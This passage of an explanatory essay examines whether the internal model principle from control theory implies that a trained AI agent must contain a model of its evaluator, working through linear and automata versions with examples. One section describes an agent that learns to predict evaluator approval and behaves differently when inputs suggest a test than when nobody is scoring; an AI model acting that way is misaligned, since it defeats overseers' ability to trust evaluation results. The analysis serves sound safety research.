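# Does the internal model principle imply that a trained agent must contain a model of its evaluator?

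## What is the internal model principle, and why would it apply to an AI's evaluator?

The internal model principle is a family of theorems in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with holding a machine or process at a desired value despite outside disturbances. According to these theorems, a regulator that completely cancels a whole class of disturbances, and still does so after small changes in the machine it controls, must contain something that can generate those same disturbances. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham established the principle in the 1970s. Biologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have since borrowed it, as have a few AI safety researchers, who want a result like this so they can infer what must be inside a system from how well it performs.

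The principle might extend by analogy to AI agents trained on a score. Training raises the score and keeps it high, and the score comes from something outside the agent, such as a reward function, a test suite or a human rater. If the principle does apply, every well-trained agent contains a model of whatever scores it, whether or not its developers wanted one.

### Regulation

Cruise control has all the parts that the theorems require. The car is the *plant*, the system being controlled. The unit that opens and closes the throttle is the *regulator*, also called the controller. The *exosystem* is the outside source of disturbances such as hills and headwinds, and by convention it also supplies the target speed, such as the 100 km/h a driver sets. The difference between the actual speed and the target is the *error signal*, which the regulator has to bring to zero. With a thermostat, the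 plant is the room and the exosystem is mostly the weather.

The exosystem runs by its own rule, and nothing the regulator does affects it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, write this into their definitions. Let E, P and C stand for the present states of exosystem, plant and regulator, and E′, P′ and C′ for their next states. Then:

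- E′ = f(E)
- P′ = g(P, E, C)
- C′ = h(C, P)

The exosystem's next state depends on E alone. For example, a hill gets no steeper or flatter when a car drives up it. Baltieri and colleagues report that Wonham once called the exosystem a "convenient fiction", a placeholder for whatever disturbances the regulator has to compensate for.

A simple regulator shows why an error signal alone is not enough. Suppose the throttle opens two extra units for every km/h the car is below its target of 100 km/h, and a long steady hill requires six extra units. The car settles at 97 km/h. It cannot get back to 100, because the extra throttle would be zero at that speed. Doubling the response halves the gap to 1.5 km/h, and further increases shrink the gap but never close it. The standard solution is an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of the error over time. Once the total is large enough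 to supply the six extra units, the error can fall to zero and the throttle stays open. An integrator's output is constant when the error is zero, and a steady hill is a constant disturbance. The regulator now has a *signal copy*, a part that can generate the class of signals it must cancel.

A designer who knew the hill in advance could build in six units of throttle and skip the integrator, but that setting would be wrong once the car carried a heavier load. This is why regulation must be *robust*, meaning that the error still goes to zero after small changes in the plant. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), on systems with several inputs and outputs, states the engineer's problem as finding a controller that copes with both the disturbance and perturbations inside the plant.

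### Where the principle came from

Engineers knew that adding a model to error feedback improves regulation well before the theorem was proved. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces this lesson to the classical theory of feedback, which had a sound footing by the 1930s thanks to research at the Bell Telephone Laboratories. Error feedback alone needs strong amplification to reduce the final error. Adding a model of the reference signal's source eliminates the final error with moderate amplification, even when the system's parameters vary within reason. This left open the converse question of whether a regulator that performs this well *must* have this structure.

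The title of Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, became the slogan for the general idea, but their theorem is a different and weaker result. They worked in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines, and were as interested in brains as in airport control towers. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and concentrated on regulation that acts before an error occurs. For example, a cow whose brain reacts only to a drop in blood temperature can't start warming itself until the temperature has dropped, whereas nerves in its skin can detect a cold wind and trigger the heating in advance.

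Error feedback can achieve more under the internal model principle, since a regulator containing the right model can use it to reach a final error of exactly zero. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) deals with linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and add up. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) proves a counterpart for abstract automata, machines that step from state to state by a fixed rule. Wonham also co-wrote a later tutorial, *Internal models in control, biology and neuroscience* (Huang, Isidori and colleagues, 2019), which extends the idea to the life sciences.

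In the linear theorem, "model" means a copy of the signal, while in the general theorem it means a *structural correspondence*, a mapping from the states of the outside system to the states of the regulator that preserves how they change over time.

Neither theorem is about learning. Wonham ends his 2018 note by remarking that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence", and he leaves adaptation and learning open for investigation. Anyone who wants to apply the principle to a trained agent therefore has to address a question he left open.

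### How an agent gets its score

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving a score. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set it out in the standard way. At time t the agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t), and the environment moves to a new state. The *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Training aims at the policy with the largest expected total reward,

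V = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. For a language model the state is the text so far and an action is the next piece of text. The reward often arrives only once, at the end of an answer or a task.

The *evaluator* is whatever produces the reward. In a game, it may be a few lines of code that read the score, and for a programming task, it may be a test suite. When no formula captures what people want, developers ask human raters to pick the better of two answers to the same request, then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The reward model can then score vast numbers of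 answers that no person will read. An automated evaluator of a language model's outputs is also called a *grader*, and it may itself be a language model working from a written list of criteria.

Any of these can be wrong. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters, watching on video, sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

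The score acts on the policy by way of the weights. In a simple version, the training program samples an action a in a state s, obtains its score R, and shifts the weights θ by

Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log π_θ(a | s).

Here b is the average score, η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ log π_θ(a | s) points in the direction that makes this action more likely. Actions that score above the average become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. The score scales the step, but the formula does not make it an input to the policy. The policy and the updating procedure together form the *training loop*.

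*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes the reward function as the only thing in the reinforcement learning framework that shapes behaviour, which is one reason to suspect that an agent becomes adapted to its evaluator. This description only partly fits language models, because they learn from a large amount of human text before they receive any reward. Many reinforcement learning methods are also *model-free*, which Belomestny and colleagues explain means that they improve the policy directly, without explicitly estimating how the environment works. If a policy trained this way contains a model of anything, that model formed without anyone designing it.

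When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights and release the policy. In deployment, the policy answers users but receives no reward or further updates. It may or may not still be monitored.

### The inference

With both vocabularies in place, the argument from control theory to evaluators takes four premises and a conclusion.

1. A trained agent keeps its score high across the situations it meets.
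2. Keeping a signal on target in spite of disturbances is regulation.
3. A robust regulator contains a model of whatever drives the signal.
4. The evaluator drives the score.
5. Therefore a trained agent contains a model of its evaluator.

The published claims closest to the idea that a trained agent must model its evaluator are about models of the world in general. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani collects papers that cite the principle, or Conant and Ashby's theorem, as proof that good behaviour requires an internal model. The closest to AI is Atkeson's 2020 paper of advice to new graduate students in robotics, which cites both results as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. Thobani rejects even this more modest claim, arguing that the theorems' definition of a model fits systems that plainly do not use one.

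Premises 1 and 2 treat the agent as the regulator. A thermostat reads the temperature while it works, but a deployed policy reads no score, and during training the updating procedure responds to the score. So it is unclear which part of a training setup is the regulator, and the conclusion may apply to the training loop rather than to the policy that developers release. A score also has no set point, since higher is always better. The highest attainable score could serve as the target, with the shortfall as the error, but the theorems require that error to reach zero, and training may never achieve this.

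Only premise 3 relies on control theory. Whether it is true depends on what the internal model principle proves for linear systems and what the general version adds. The argument also depends on whether either result establishes a model in the ordinary sense. If "model" means a copy of a signal in premise 3 but a working representation of the evaluator in the conclusion, the argument is invalid even if every premise is true.

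In Premise 4, the evaluator takes the place of the exosystem. The car doesn't affect the hill, but a grader's score depends on what the agent has just written, and developers revise a reward model when they find policies exploiting its mistakes. Anyone defending the premise therefore has to explain what changes when the evaluator responds to the agent.

The conclusion could be true even if this argument for it is bad. Other theorems, made for agents from the start, might show that an agent must know something about its evaluator without relying on premise 3. Experimenters can also look in language models for an *evaluator representation*, an internal state that predicts what the evaluator will approve and that the model's behaviour depends on. Even if the conclusion is true, an agent with such a model may not act for the evaluator's approval, just as a student may know exactly what the examiner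 likes and still write what she thinks is right.

### Selection theorems

In AI safety, the principle has come up mainly in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and what structure they must have. One of the central concerns of Dovetail (2025), a research group in this field, is the agent structure problem. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* defines this as the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure too. Structure means, roughly, an internal model and a search process that uses it.

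A giant lookup table that listed the best move for every situation would perform extremely well with almost none of that structure, so a proof of the conjecture needs a further condition that rules out such tables.

A *selection theorem*, John Wentworth's term, is a result that lets us infer a system's internal structure from the fact that some process selected the system for success. A result of this kind would settle the matter. The process need not be biological, and *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of an AI researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and a market in which traders thrive or go bankrupt. Training by reward is also such a process, since each update favours whatever raised the score.

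*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post from a Dovetail fellowship, was prompted by the question of whether the principle is a selection theorem. José Faustino, who worked on the same question in a fellowship with Alex Altair of Dovetail, concluded in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* that it is not one in its current form. The regulator in the general theorem does not act on the world, so it is hardly an agent, and the theorem has no measure of how well one policy performs compared with another. He proposed two modified versions, one in which approximate regulation implies an approximate model and one for regulators that change their surroundings.

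These researchers were studying world models, not models of an evaluator. One of their illustrations even reverses the roles, with a friendly AI as the regulator that comes to track the more powerful system it oversees.

Work on selection theorems has since moved to other methods. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) lists the internal model principle and Conant and Ashby's theorem among the forerunners of his results. He objects that the earlier work relies on strong axioms, covers only specialised and exactly optimal regulation, or doesn't establish what an agent must represent. Dovetail's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also reasons from an agent's competence across many goals and doesn't use control theory.

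Two agents can score equally in training even though one has learned to do the task and the other has learned to predict what the evaluator will approve and to produce that. Their outputs match wherever the evaluator judges correctly, so the score cannot distinguish them. Their outputs differ where the evaluator makes mistakes, as the raters of the robot hand did, and may also differ where there is no evaluator. An agent that represents scoring as sometimes present and sometimes absent could behave one way when its inputs suggest a test and another way when they suggest that nobody is scoring. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

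If the internal model principle does imply that a trained agent must contain a model of its evaluator, developers have to assume that every capable agent they train has one, whatever reward they choose. Otherwise, they have to inspect each agent's internals to find out.

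## What does the principle prove for linear control systems?

In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that a robust regulator for a linear system must receive feedback of the quantity it regulates, and that the feedback loop must contain a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamic structure of the disturbances and targets. "Model" here means a signal copy, and "reduplicated" means one copy for each regulated quantity. Most of the theorem can be seen in a system with a single regulated quantity, which can be solved by hand.

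### A worked example

An air conditioner has to keep a room at a target temperature. Let y be the number of degrees by which the room is above the target, so that y is also the error signal. The temperature obeys

y′ = −y + bu + d.

Here y′ is the rate at which y changes, whereas in the earlier equations for exosystem, plant and regulator the same mark meant the next state. The term −y makes the room drift back to the target when nothing disturbs it. The disturbance d is heat from sunlight and appliances. The regulator's output u is the setting of the air conditioner, negative when it cools, and b is the unit's strength, which its designer believes to be 1. With d = 5 and the unit off, the room settles five degrees above the target.

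*Proportional control* cools in proportion to the error, with u = −9y. The equation becomes y′ = −10y + 5, and the temperature stops changing at y = 0.5. Some error has to remain, as it did for the car on the hill.

*Integral control* cools in proportion to a running total z of the error, with z′ = y and u = −9z. The total changes whenever y is nonzero, so the only resting point is y = 0 with z = 5/(9b). The room settles there for every positive b, so a stronger or weaker unit changes the final value of z, but the error still goes to zero.

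*Feedforward control* measures the disturbance and applies its opposite, u = −d. This cancels the disturbance exactly if b is 1, but if b is 1.1, the unit overcools and the room settles at −0.5. The regulator doesn't measure the temperature, so it can't correct the error.

Suppose next that the disturbance rises and falls as d = 5 sin(2t). With the unit off, the error swings with an amplitude of 2.24. Integral control with the same gain of 9 brings that down only to about 1.86, which is worse than proportional control manages. An integrator's output moves only when there is an error, and it takes a moving output to cancel a moving disturbance. The remedy is a component that oscillates at the right frequency without any input:

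- z₁′ = 2z₂ + y
- z₂′ = −2z₁
- u = −9y − kz₁, with k any positive number

While y is zero, the pair (z₁, z₂) moves around a circle and z₁ traces a sine wave of frequency 2. The wave's size and timing depend on where the pair started, and any error changes them until the wave cancels the disturbance. Engineers write this regulator as 9 + ks/(s² + 4), where multiplying by s means taking the rate of change and dividing by s means keeping a running total. The regulator removes the oscillation completely, again for every positive b.

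The table gives the final error for each regulator, or its amplitude where the error goes on oscillating.

| Regulator | d = 5, b = 1 | d = 5, b = 1.1 | d = 5 sin(2t), b = 1 | d = 5 sin(2t), b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 9 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Feedforward, u = −d | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Integral, 9/s | 0 | 0 | 1.86 | 1.61 |
| With oscillator, 9 + ks/(s² + 4) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
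| With both, 9 + 9/s + ks/(s² + 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that must handle both constant disturbances and the sine wave, or any sum of them, needs an integrator to deal with the constants and an oscillator to remove the sine wave. The integrator alone does little about the sine wave, and the oscillator alone has no effect on the error that a constant leaves.

### The theorem for any linear system

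The general case has the same parts, with lists of numbers in place of single numbers and matrices in place of the coefficients. Paunonen (2015), in *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems*, sets it out in a form that, with one minor term left out, comes to this:

- Exosystem: v′ = Sv
- Plant: x′ = Ax + Bu + Ev
- Error: e = Cx + Fv
- Regulator: z′ = G₁z + G₂e, and u = Kz

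The matrix S is the exosystem's rule. E describes how the exosystem disturbs the plant, and F describes how it sets the target. The regulator receives only the error e. In the air-conditioning example with integral control, A is −1, B is b, G₁ is 0, G₂ is 1 and K is −9.

Robust regulation then means three things. First, the loop of plant and regulator is stable, so any motion dies out when the exosystem sends no signal. Second, the error goes to zero from every starting state of the plant, regulator and exosystem. Third, the error still goes to zero when A, B, C, E and F change, as long as the loop stays stable. This definition does not cover changes in S.

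The eigenvalues of S are numbers that describe the natural motions of the exosystem. An eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to a constant, and a pair ±2i to an oscillation of frequency 2. According to the theorem, a regulator that stabilises the loop achieves robust regulation if and only if G₁ has every eigenvalue of S, with at least p independent directions of motion for each, where p is the number of regulated outputs. For signals such as ramps, G₁ also needs chains of integrators at least as long as those in the exosystem.

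In the example, the regulator contains a literal copy of the exosystem. The exosystem produces 5 sin(2t) using two variables that satisfy v₁′ = 2v₂ and v₂′ = −2v₁. When the error is zero, the regulator's oscillator obeys the same two equations.

The need for one copy of the model per output is less obvious than the need for a copy at all. Suppose two rooms each receive five units of heat, and a single integrator, fed with the sum of the two errors, drives both air conditioners equally. This works while the rooms are identical. If the second room then receives a fifth more heat than the first, the integrator stops adjusting when the errors add up to zero, which leaves the first room half a degree too cold and the second half a degree too warm. A single integrator fixes the ratio of cooling between the rooms, but a small change in the plant can require any nearby ratio.

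Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, point out that some perturbations of a plant may be unrealistic in practice, and that a controller that has to be robust only to a smaller set of them does not always need a full internal model. For example, the single integrator is enough if both rooms are certain to receive equal heat.

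None of this requires a disturbance. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* proves that the copy is necessary using only target signals. This matters because, in many settings, an evaluator is easier to picture as the source of a target than as a source of interference.

### Why the regulator must contain a copy

The argument for necessity starts from zero error. In the room example, if y stays at zero then y′ is also zero, and the temperature equation reduces to 0 = bu + d, so the regulator must output u = −d/b. Its input is the error, which is zero. The regulator must therefore contain a part that can keep producing −d/b with zero input, for every d in the class, and that part is the signal copy.

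The error only approaches zero, so the argument needs one more step. Paunonen splits the error into a term that decays because the loop is stable and a term that the exosystem sustains. The sustained term is either zero at all times or never decays, so if the whole error tends to zero, the sustained term must be zero at all times. The argument then applies to the motion that remains after the other term has decayed.

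*Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) turns the same idea into a definition. A regulator has the "explicit internal model property" if it can generate all the required signals while the error is identically zero. Because the definition refers only to what the regulator can produce, it also covers signals that have corners or never repeat.

The converse, that a copy is enough, has an equally short proof for constants. In a stable loop with a constant disturbance, everything settles, including the running total z. Once z stops changing, z′ = 0, and since z′ is the error, the error is zero. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (Cichella and Marconi, 2026) extends this argument to targets and disturbances that are polynomials in time. For a polynomial of degree n, the regulator needs a chain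 of n + 1 integrators for each output, and differentiating n + 1 times shows that the error goes to zero.

The argument for constants doesn't use the air conditioner's strength b, which affects whether the loop is stable but not where the error settles. Designers therefore build in the copy first, then choose the remaining parameters to stabilise the loop. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) makes a similar division, in which designers use what they know about the plant to stabilise it, and the only necessary model is of the exosystem. This differs greatly from Conant and Ashby's title, since a regulator can satisfy the linear theorem without containing any model of the system it regulates.

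### What each assumption does

If the disturbance fades, the regulator needs no copy of it. For example, if a heat disturbance decays as d = 5e^(−t), the room eventually settles at its target under proportional control, or under no control. The theorem therefore concerns persistent signals, such as constants, ramps and steady oscillations. Lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, assume from the start that the exosystem is "antistable", meaning that none of its natural motions dies out. Colaneri, Incremona and Mirkin likewise conclude that the regulator's internal model does not need parts that decay.

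The principle depends heavily on the requirement that the final error be exactly zero. Under proportional control, raising the gain from 9 to 999 cuts the room's final error from 0.5 to 0.005, and the regulator still contains no integrator. In a real plant, delays limit how high the gain can go, but within that limit a regulator can be very good without an internal model.

*About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) names three degrees of success. In approximate regulation, the error ends up within some bound ε. In practical regulation, the engineer can make ε as small as desired by tuning. In asymptotic regulation, ε is zero. The linear theorem is about asymptotic regulation, but proportional control of the room achieves only practical regulation.

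A robust regulator cannot rely on a copy that the plant happens to contain. Take a water tank whose level y rises at the rate of inflow, y′ = u, with a target of 11 cm. The rule u = 11 − y brings the level to exactly 11, even though the regulator has no memory. This works because the tank is itself an integrator. Its level is a running total of what has flowed in. If the tank leaks slightly, so that y′ = −0.1y + u, the same rule leaves the level at 10. To reach 11 with or without the leak, the regulator must contain its own integrator.

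"Robust" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because only the plant may change. Bin and colleagues note that the exosystem's rule stays fixed in this tradition, and that engineers call the problem *adaptive* regulation when the rule may vary. The copy inside the regulator must also stay fixed. If the air conditioner's integrator leaks, with z′ = y − 0.1z, the room settles about 0.05 too warm instead of reaching its target. *Synthesis of multivariable regulators* (Francis, Sebakhy and Wonham, 1974), from the year before the theorem, approached the subject as a design problem and also required the copy of the signal model to be invariant.

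Error feedback is the remaining assumption, and feedforward control shows what happens without it. The rule u = −d has no internal dynamics and doesn't generate the disturbance, which a sensor supplies. The corresponding general regulator in the KTH notes measures the full state of both plant and exosystem and combines the measurements with fixed weights. The exosystem's rule S appears in the equations for those weights, and the notes present this as evidence for the internal model principle. (For the room, the equations give u = −d/b, which is the feedforward rule.) But the designer uses the model to calculate the weights and then installs only the resulting constants, so the finished regulator contains no model.

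Wonham asserts that error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model, and that perfect regulation that is also robust implies both error feedback and an internal model. So a designer who requires robustness does not need to assume error feedback separately. Feedforward fails at b = 1.1 because it lacks error feedback.

Engineers still have some freedom over where they put the model of the signal. *Adaptive and Switching Internal Model Design* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for plants that are already stable but whose equations are not known in advance. These methods place the model outside the main feedback loop and adjust it as the system runs.

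### Detection in place of robustness

Perfect regulation alone does not imply an internal model, so the proof needs a further condition. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* gives the example of a system whose output is zero whatever its input. The system regulates perfectly against every disturbance, yet it contains nothing that generates any of them. A room buried too deep for the weather to reach it is such a system.

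Francis and Wonham exclude this case by requiring robustness, since a small change in the plant would let some of the disturbance through. Sontag had biology in mind, where that requirement is awkward, partly because cells don't come divided into plant and controller. The requirement is also hard to test. For a bacterium, it would mean that regulation survives arbitrary direct connections from the chemicals outside to the motors that drive its swimming.

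He replaces robustness with *signal detection*, the requirement that a sudden change in the input show up in the output, at least briefly. Formally, for some number r, the r-th derivative of the output must depend directly on the present input in every state of the system, while the lower derivatives must not. For a linear system, this means only that the input has some effect on the output. The air-conditioned room meets this condition because it warms briefly whenever the sun comes out.

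Sontag proves that, under this condition and two technical ones, a system that adapts to a class of inputs contains a subsystem that can generate every input in the class. The subsystem receives only the system's output, and it can generate these inputs when that output is zero. The inputs must be generated by an exosystem whose states keep returning close to where they started. The theorem holds for many nonlinear systems as well as linear ones.

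For linear systems the proof is a piece of algebra, and the room shows how it goes. With integral control and b = 1, the effect of the disturbance on the temperature is

y = s/(s² + s + 9) · d.

The numerator is zero at s = 0, the value that belongs to constants, and so constant disturbances have no lasting effect. Divide the denominator by the numerator: s² + s + 9 = (s + 1)·s + 9. The equation then rearranges to

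y = 1/(s + 1) · (d − (9/s)·y).

The factor 1/(s + 1) represents the room, and 9/s represents the integrator with its gain. No step in the algebra depends on the assumption that there is a regulator. Whenever a system blocks a persistent signal, the same division produces a feedback part that can generate the signal.

That feedback part need not be a separate object. Sontag applies his result to a published model of how the bacterium *E. coli* senses chemicals. The input is the concentration of a chemical outside the cell, and the output is the difference between the activity of the cell's receptors and its resting level. The activity returns to its resting level whatever the concentration, which leaves the cell ready to detect the next change. The model tracks the amounts of receptor that have and have not bound the chemical. Their sum changes at a rate equal to the output, so the integrator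 is the total amount of receptor. This total meets the theorem's definition of a signal copy, although no part of the cell has the specific function of modelling the outside world.

Sontag drops the division into plant and controller, so his theorem shows only that the copy is somewhere in the whole system. A result of this form for a trained agent and the procedure that trains it would not by itself show that the copy is in the agent.

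### What the copy contains

An integrator's model of a disturbance consists only of the ability to generate any constant signal. The same integrator can correct for steady heat from sunlight, an oven or a crowd. Even the number it settles on does not identify the disturbance, because that number is the amount of correction required, which depends on both the disturbance and the plant. In the room, the number is d/(9b), where d is the heat and b is the air conditioner's strength. It is 5/9 when d is 5 and b is 1, and also when d is 5.5 and b is 1.1.

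The same reasoning applies when the outside source is an evaluator. Suppose a grader rewards answers of exactly 200 words, and some mechanism lengthens or shortens a system's answers according to a running total of the shortfall. If that mechanism brings the length to 200 despite changes in the system, it satisfies the linear theorem. Its copy of the evaluator is one integrator. The same integrator would work if the target were 300, or if the target came from a human rater, a test suite or a reward model. It contains no information about why the evaluator prefers that length or what else the evaluator checks.

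The linear theorem supports a narrower claim than premise 3 of the argument about evaluators, which was that a robust regulator contains a model of whatever drives the signal. According to the theorem, a regulator that robustly brings its error to exactly zero against a class of persistent signals contains something that can generate signals of that class. The source matters only through the signals it produces, so two sources that produce the same class of signals require the same signal generator in the regulator.

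A defender of premise 3 can reply that an evaluator's demands are much more complex than a constant. Something that could generate everything a demanding evaluator might ask for, in the right order and at the right time, would be much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model of the evaluator. This reply is fair, and it means the size of the copy matters.

### Size and calibration

A larger exosystem requires a larger copy in the regulator. Cichella and Marconi stress that the regulator must contain every mode of the exosystem, repeated for each error signal. Tracking polynomial targets of degree 3 with five outputs takes twenty integrators. Each additional frequency in an oscillating disturbance adds two states per output, so fifty frequencies and ten outputs would require a thousand states.

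The theorem guarantees where the error ends up but little about how it gets there. Cichella and Marconi find that a larger internal model also tends to worsen behaviour along the way, with sharp peaks and rapid oscillations in the regulator's output that a real motor might be unable to follow. They smooth the output with a filter and use a copy of the plant to keep the filter from disrupting the loop. On a simple plant, the resulting regulator still works after the actuator has lost 55% of its effectiveness, whereas the unfiltered version fails at that loss. Their regulator therefore contains a model of the plant, but the model is there to smooth the behaviour, and the principle doesn't require it.

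For a broad enough class of signals, no finite copy is sufficient. Paunonen and Pohjolainen treat the case in which the target may be any continuous periodic signal, however jagged. Such signals can contain infinitely many frequencies, so the exosystem and the copy both have infinitely many dimensions, and the loop usually can't settle at a guaranteed exponential rate. This limits the defender's reply about rich evaluators, because the theorem applies only to agents that achieve exact robust regulation. If the evaluator's demands are too varied for any finite regulator to meet exactly, a finite agent doesn't achieve such regulation, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contains an enormous model, or any model at all.

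The copy must also be accurate. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) describes this requirement as the main obstacle to using the principle outside engineering. An integrator needs no calibration, because the same rule generates all constants. The paper attributes the success of integral control in industry, and its apparent importance in biology, to this property. An oscillator, however, must have the right frequency. If the regulator in the room has its oscillator set to a frequency of 2, with k = 9, and the disturbance has a frequency of 2.1, an error of amplitude 0.11 remains indefinitely.

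The usual remedy is to let the regulator estimate the frequency as it runs. Sepulchre and colleagues object that adaptation has historically reduced robustness. They also question whether there is always a true value to estimate in a variable environment.

They propose regulating events and leaving the exact path between them free. For a pendulum, the events might be the moments at which it passes the vertical, and many different swings can pass it at the same moments. They take encouragement from an experiment in which researchers stimulated a single neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, the timing of its spikes soon drifted apart between trials. When the researchers replayed an identical, irregular current each time, the spikes came at almost the same moments in every trial. A system can therefore produce dependable events even when its continuous motion is unreliable.

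A test suite that passes or fails a program, or an overseer who approves or rejects an action, also produces events. Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a theory of event regulation, so whether a regulator of events must contain a model of their source is an open question.

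## What does the general version prove, and does it establish a model in the ordinary sense?

The general version of the principle doesn't require quantities that can be added, such as temperature, so it applies to a pass-or-fail test suite as well as to a heated room. Wonham (1976) proved it for abstract automata, starting from general definitions of feedback and observability. Wonham's 2018 note restates it using only sets of states and rules for moving between them.

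The theorem proves something much weaker than the existence of a model in the ordinary sense. Wonham introduces it with two examples of such models. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that a working model of reality in our minds lets us predict events. Mark Twain's teacher on the Mississippi told him to learn the shape of the river so well that he could steer by the shape in his head and ignore the one before his eyes.

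### The four conditions

Let x be the joint state of exosystem, plant and regulator, which is (E, P, C) in the earlier notation. A single rule F takes it to the next joint state, F(x). The function c reads off the regulator's part, so c(x) = C. The joint states in which the error is zero form the set K of good states. Wonham assumes the following:

- *Stability*: from every starting point, the system enters a set A of settled states within a finite number of steps and never leaves it. A contains exactly one joint state for each state of the exosystem.
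- *Perfect regulation*: every settled state is good.
- *Error feedback*: while the joint state is good, the regulator runs on its own. If x and y are both good and c(x) = c(y), then c(F(x)) = c(F(y)).
- *Detectability*: if x and y are different settled states, then the sequences c(x), c(F(x)), c(F(F(x))), … and c(y), c(F(y)), c(F(F(y))), … differ somewhere.

Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the regulator and plant to "an attentive but passive audience".

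The name "error feedback" is confusing, because the condition describes a regulator that is unaffected by its surroundings. The reasoning is that a regulator that responds only to errors receives no input while the error is zero, so its next state can depend only on its present one.

Two examples in *Distilling the internal model principle* show what detectability adds. In the first, a robot steps to the right along the whole numbers, and an observer records only whether its position is even or odd. The record alternates predictably, but the observer cannot tell from it whether the robot is at 2 or at 200, so detectability fails. In the second, the system's state is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. Each step deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest to the left, and the observer sees only the first digit. Detectability holds because the full sequence of observations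 gives every digit of the starting number.

When detectability fails, Wonham merges the exosystem states that the regulator never distinguishes. This limits what the theorem can show about evaluators. Suppose an evaluator checks both accuracy and length, but an agent's internal states respond only to the length requirement. After the merger, the exosystem contains only length requirements, and the agent has a model of those but of nothing else the evaluator checks.

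### Why the states match one to one

The proof first finds a rule for the regulator alone. Take any regulator state C that occurs in some good joint state. Pick such a joint state, apply F, and read off the regulator's part of the result. Error feedback guarantees that every choice of joint state gives the same answer, so there is a single rule G with

G(c(x)) = c(F(x)) for every good x.

Settled states are good, so this equation holds for them too. Running the whole system for one step puts the regulator in the same state as applying G to the regulator's current state.

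Suppose that two settled states x and y have the same regulator state. By error feedback, F(x) and F(y) also share a regulator state. F(x) and F(y) are settled too, and therefore good, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. The two sequences of regulator states are therefore identical. By detectability, different settled states produce different sequences, so x and y are the same state.

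Each exosystem state therefore has its own regulator state, and the regulator moves from one to the next just as the exosystem does. This structural correspondence also sets a minimum size for the regulator. For example, if the evaluator cycles through seven different standards, the regulator must have at least seven states.

The proof needs both detectability and error feedback. In the binary example, detectability holds, but a first digit of 1 doesn't determine the next digit, and countless numbers share that first digit. Thobani points out that the two conditions seem to conflict, since detectability makes the regulator's states depend on the exosystem while error feedback cuts the regulator off from it. They are compatible because early errors bring in the information, and the regulator runs on its own only after the errors stop.

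Wonham can also derive error feedback from robustness. He considers a family of versions of the system and requires stability, perfect regulation and detectability in each. He also assumes the family is rich enough that, while the regulator's state stays fixed, the variations take the exosystem through all its states and the plant through all of its own. If regulation remains perfect throughout, the regulator's next state can't depend on the state of the exosystem or the plant. Even here, the exosystem's rule stays the same, and a variation only moves the exosystem onto a different path that obeys it.

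### An evaluator that alternates

Suppose an agent submits one report a day to a grader that alternates between a strict and a lenient standard. On strict days the grader requires a check of every figure. On lenient days it deducts points for the delay a full check causes. The agent can do a full check or a quick one, so the good states are a strict day with a full check and a lenient day with a quick one. (The example needs no separate plant.) The agent switches between the two checks every day, except that after a day with an error it repeats that day's type of check.

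All four conditions hold. If the agent does a quick check on a strict day, the next day is lenient and the agent repeats its quick check, which is now right. The other bad state also leads to a good one in one day. From then on the system alternates between the two good states. These have different agent states, so error feedback and detectability both hold. The rule G turns full into quick and quick into full, which is the grader's rule with full and quick in place of strict and lenient, so by the theorem's definition the agent contains a model of its evaluator.

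Suppose the grader misses a change and stays lenient on Wednesday. The table compares the agent just described, the *corrector*, with two others. The *alternator* switches every day whatever happens. The *reader* has no routine and follows a notice that the grader posts each morning.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's standard | strict | lenient | lenient | strict | lenient | strict |
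| Alternator | full | quick | full (wrong) | quick (wrong) | full (wrong) | quick (wrong) |
| Corrector | full | quick | full (wrong) | full | quick | full |
| Reader | full | quick | quick | full | quick | full |

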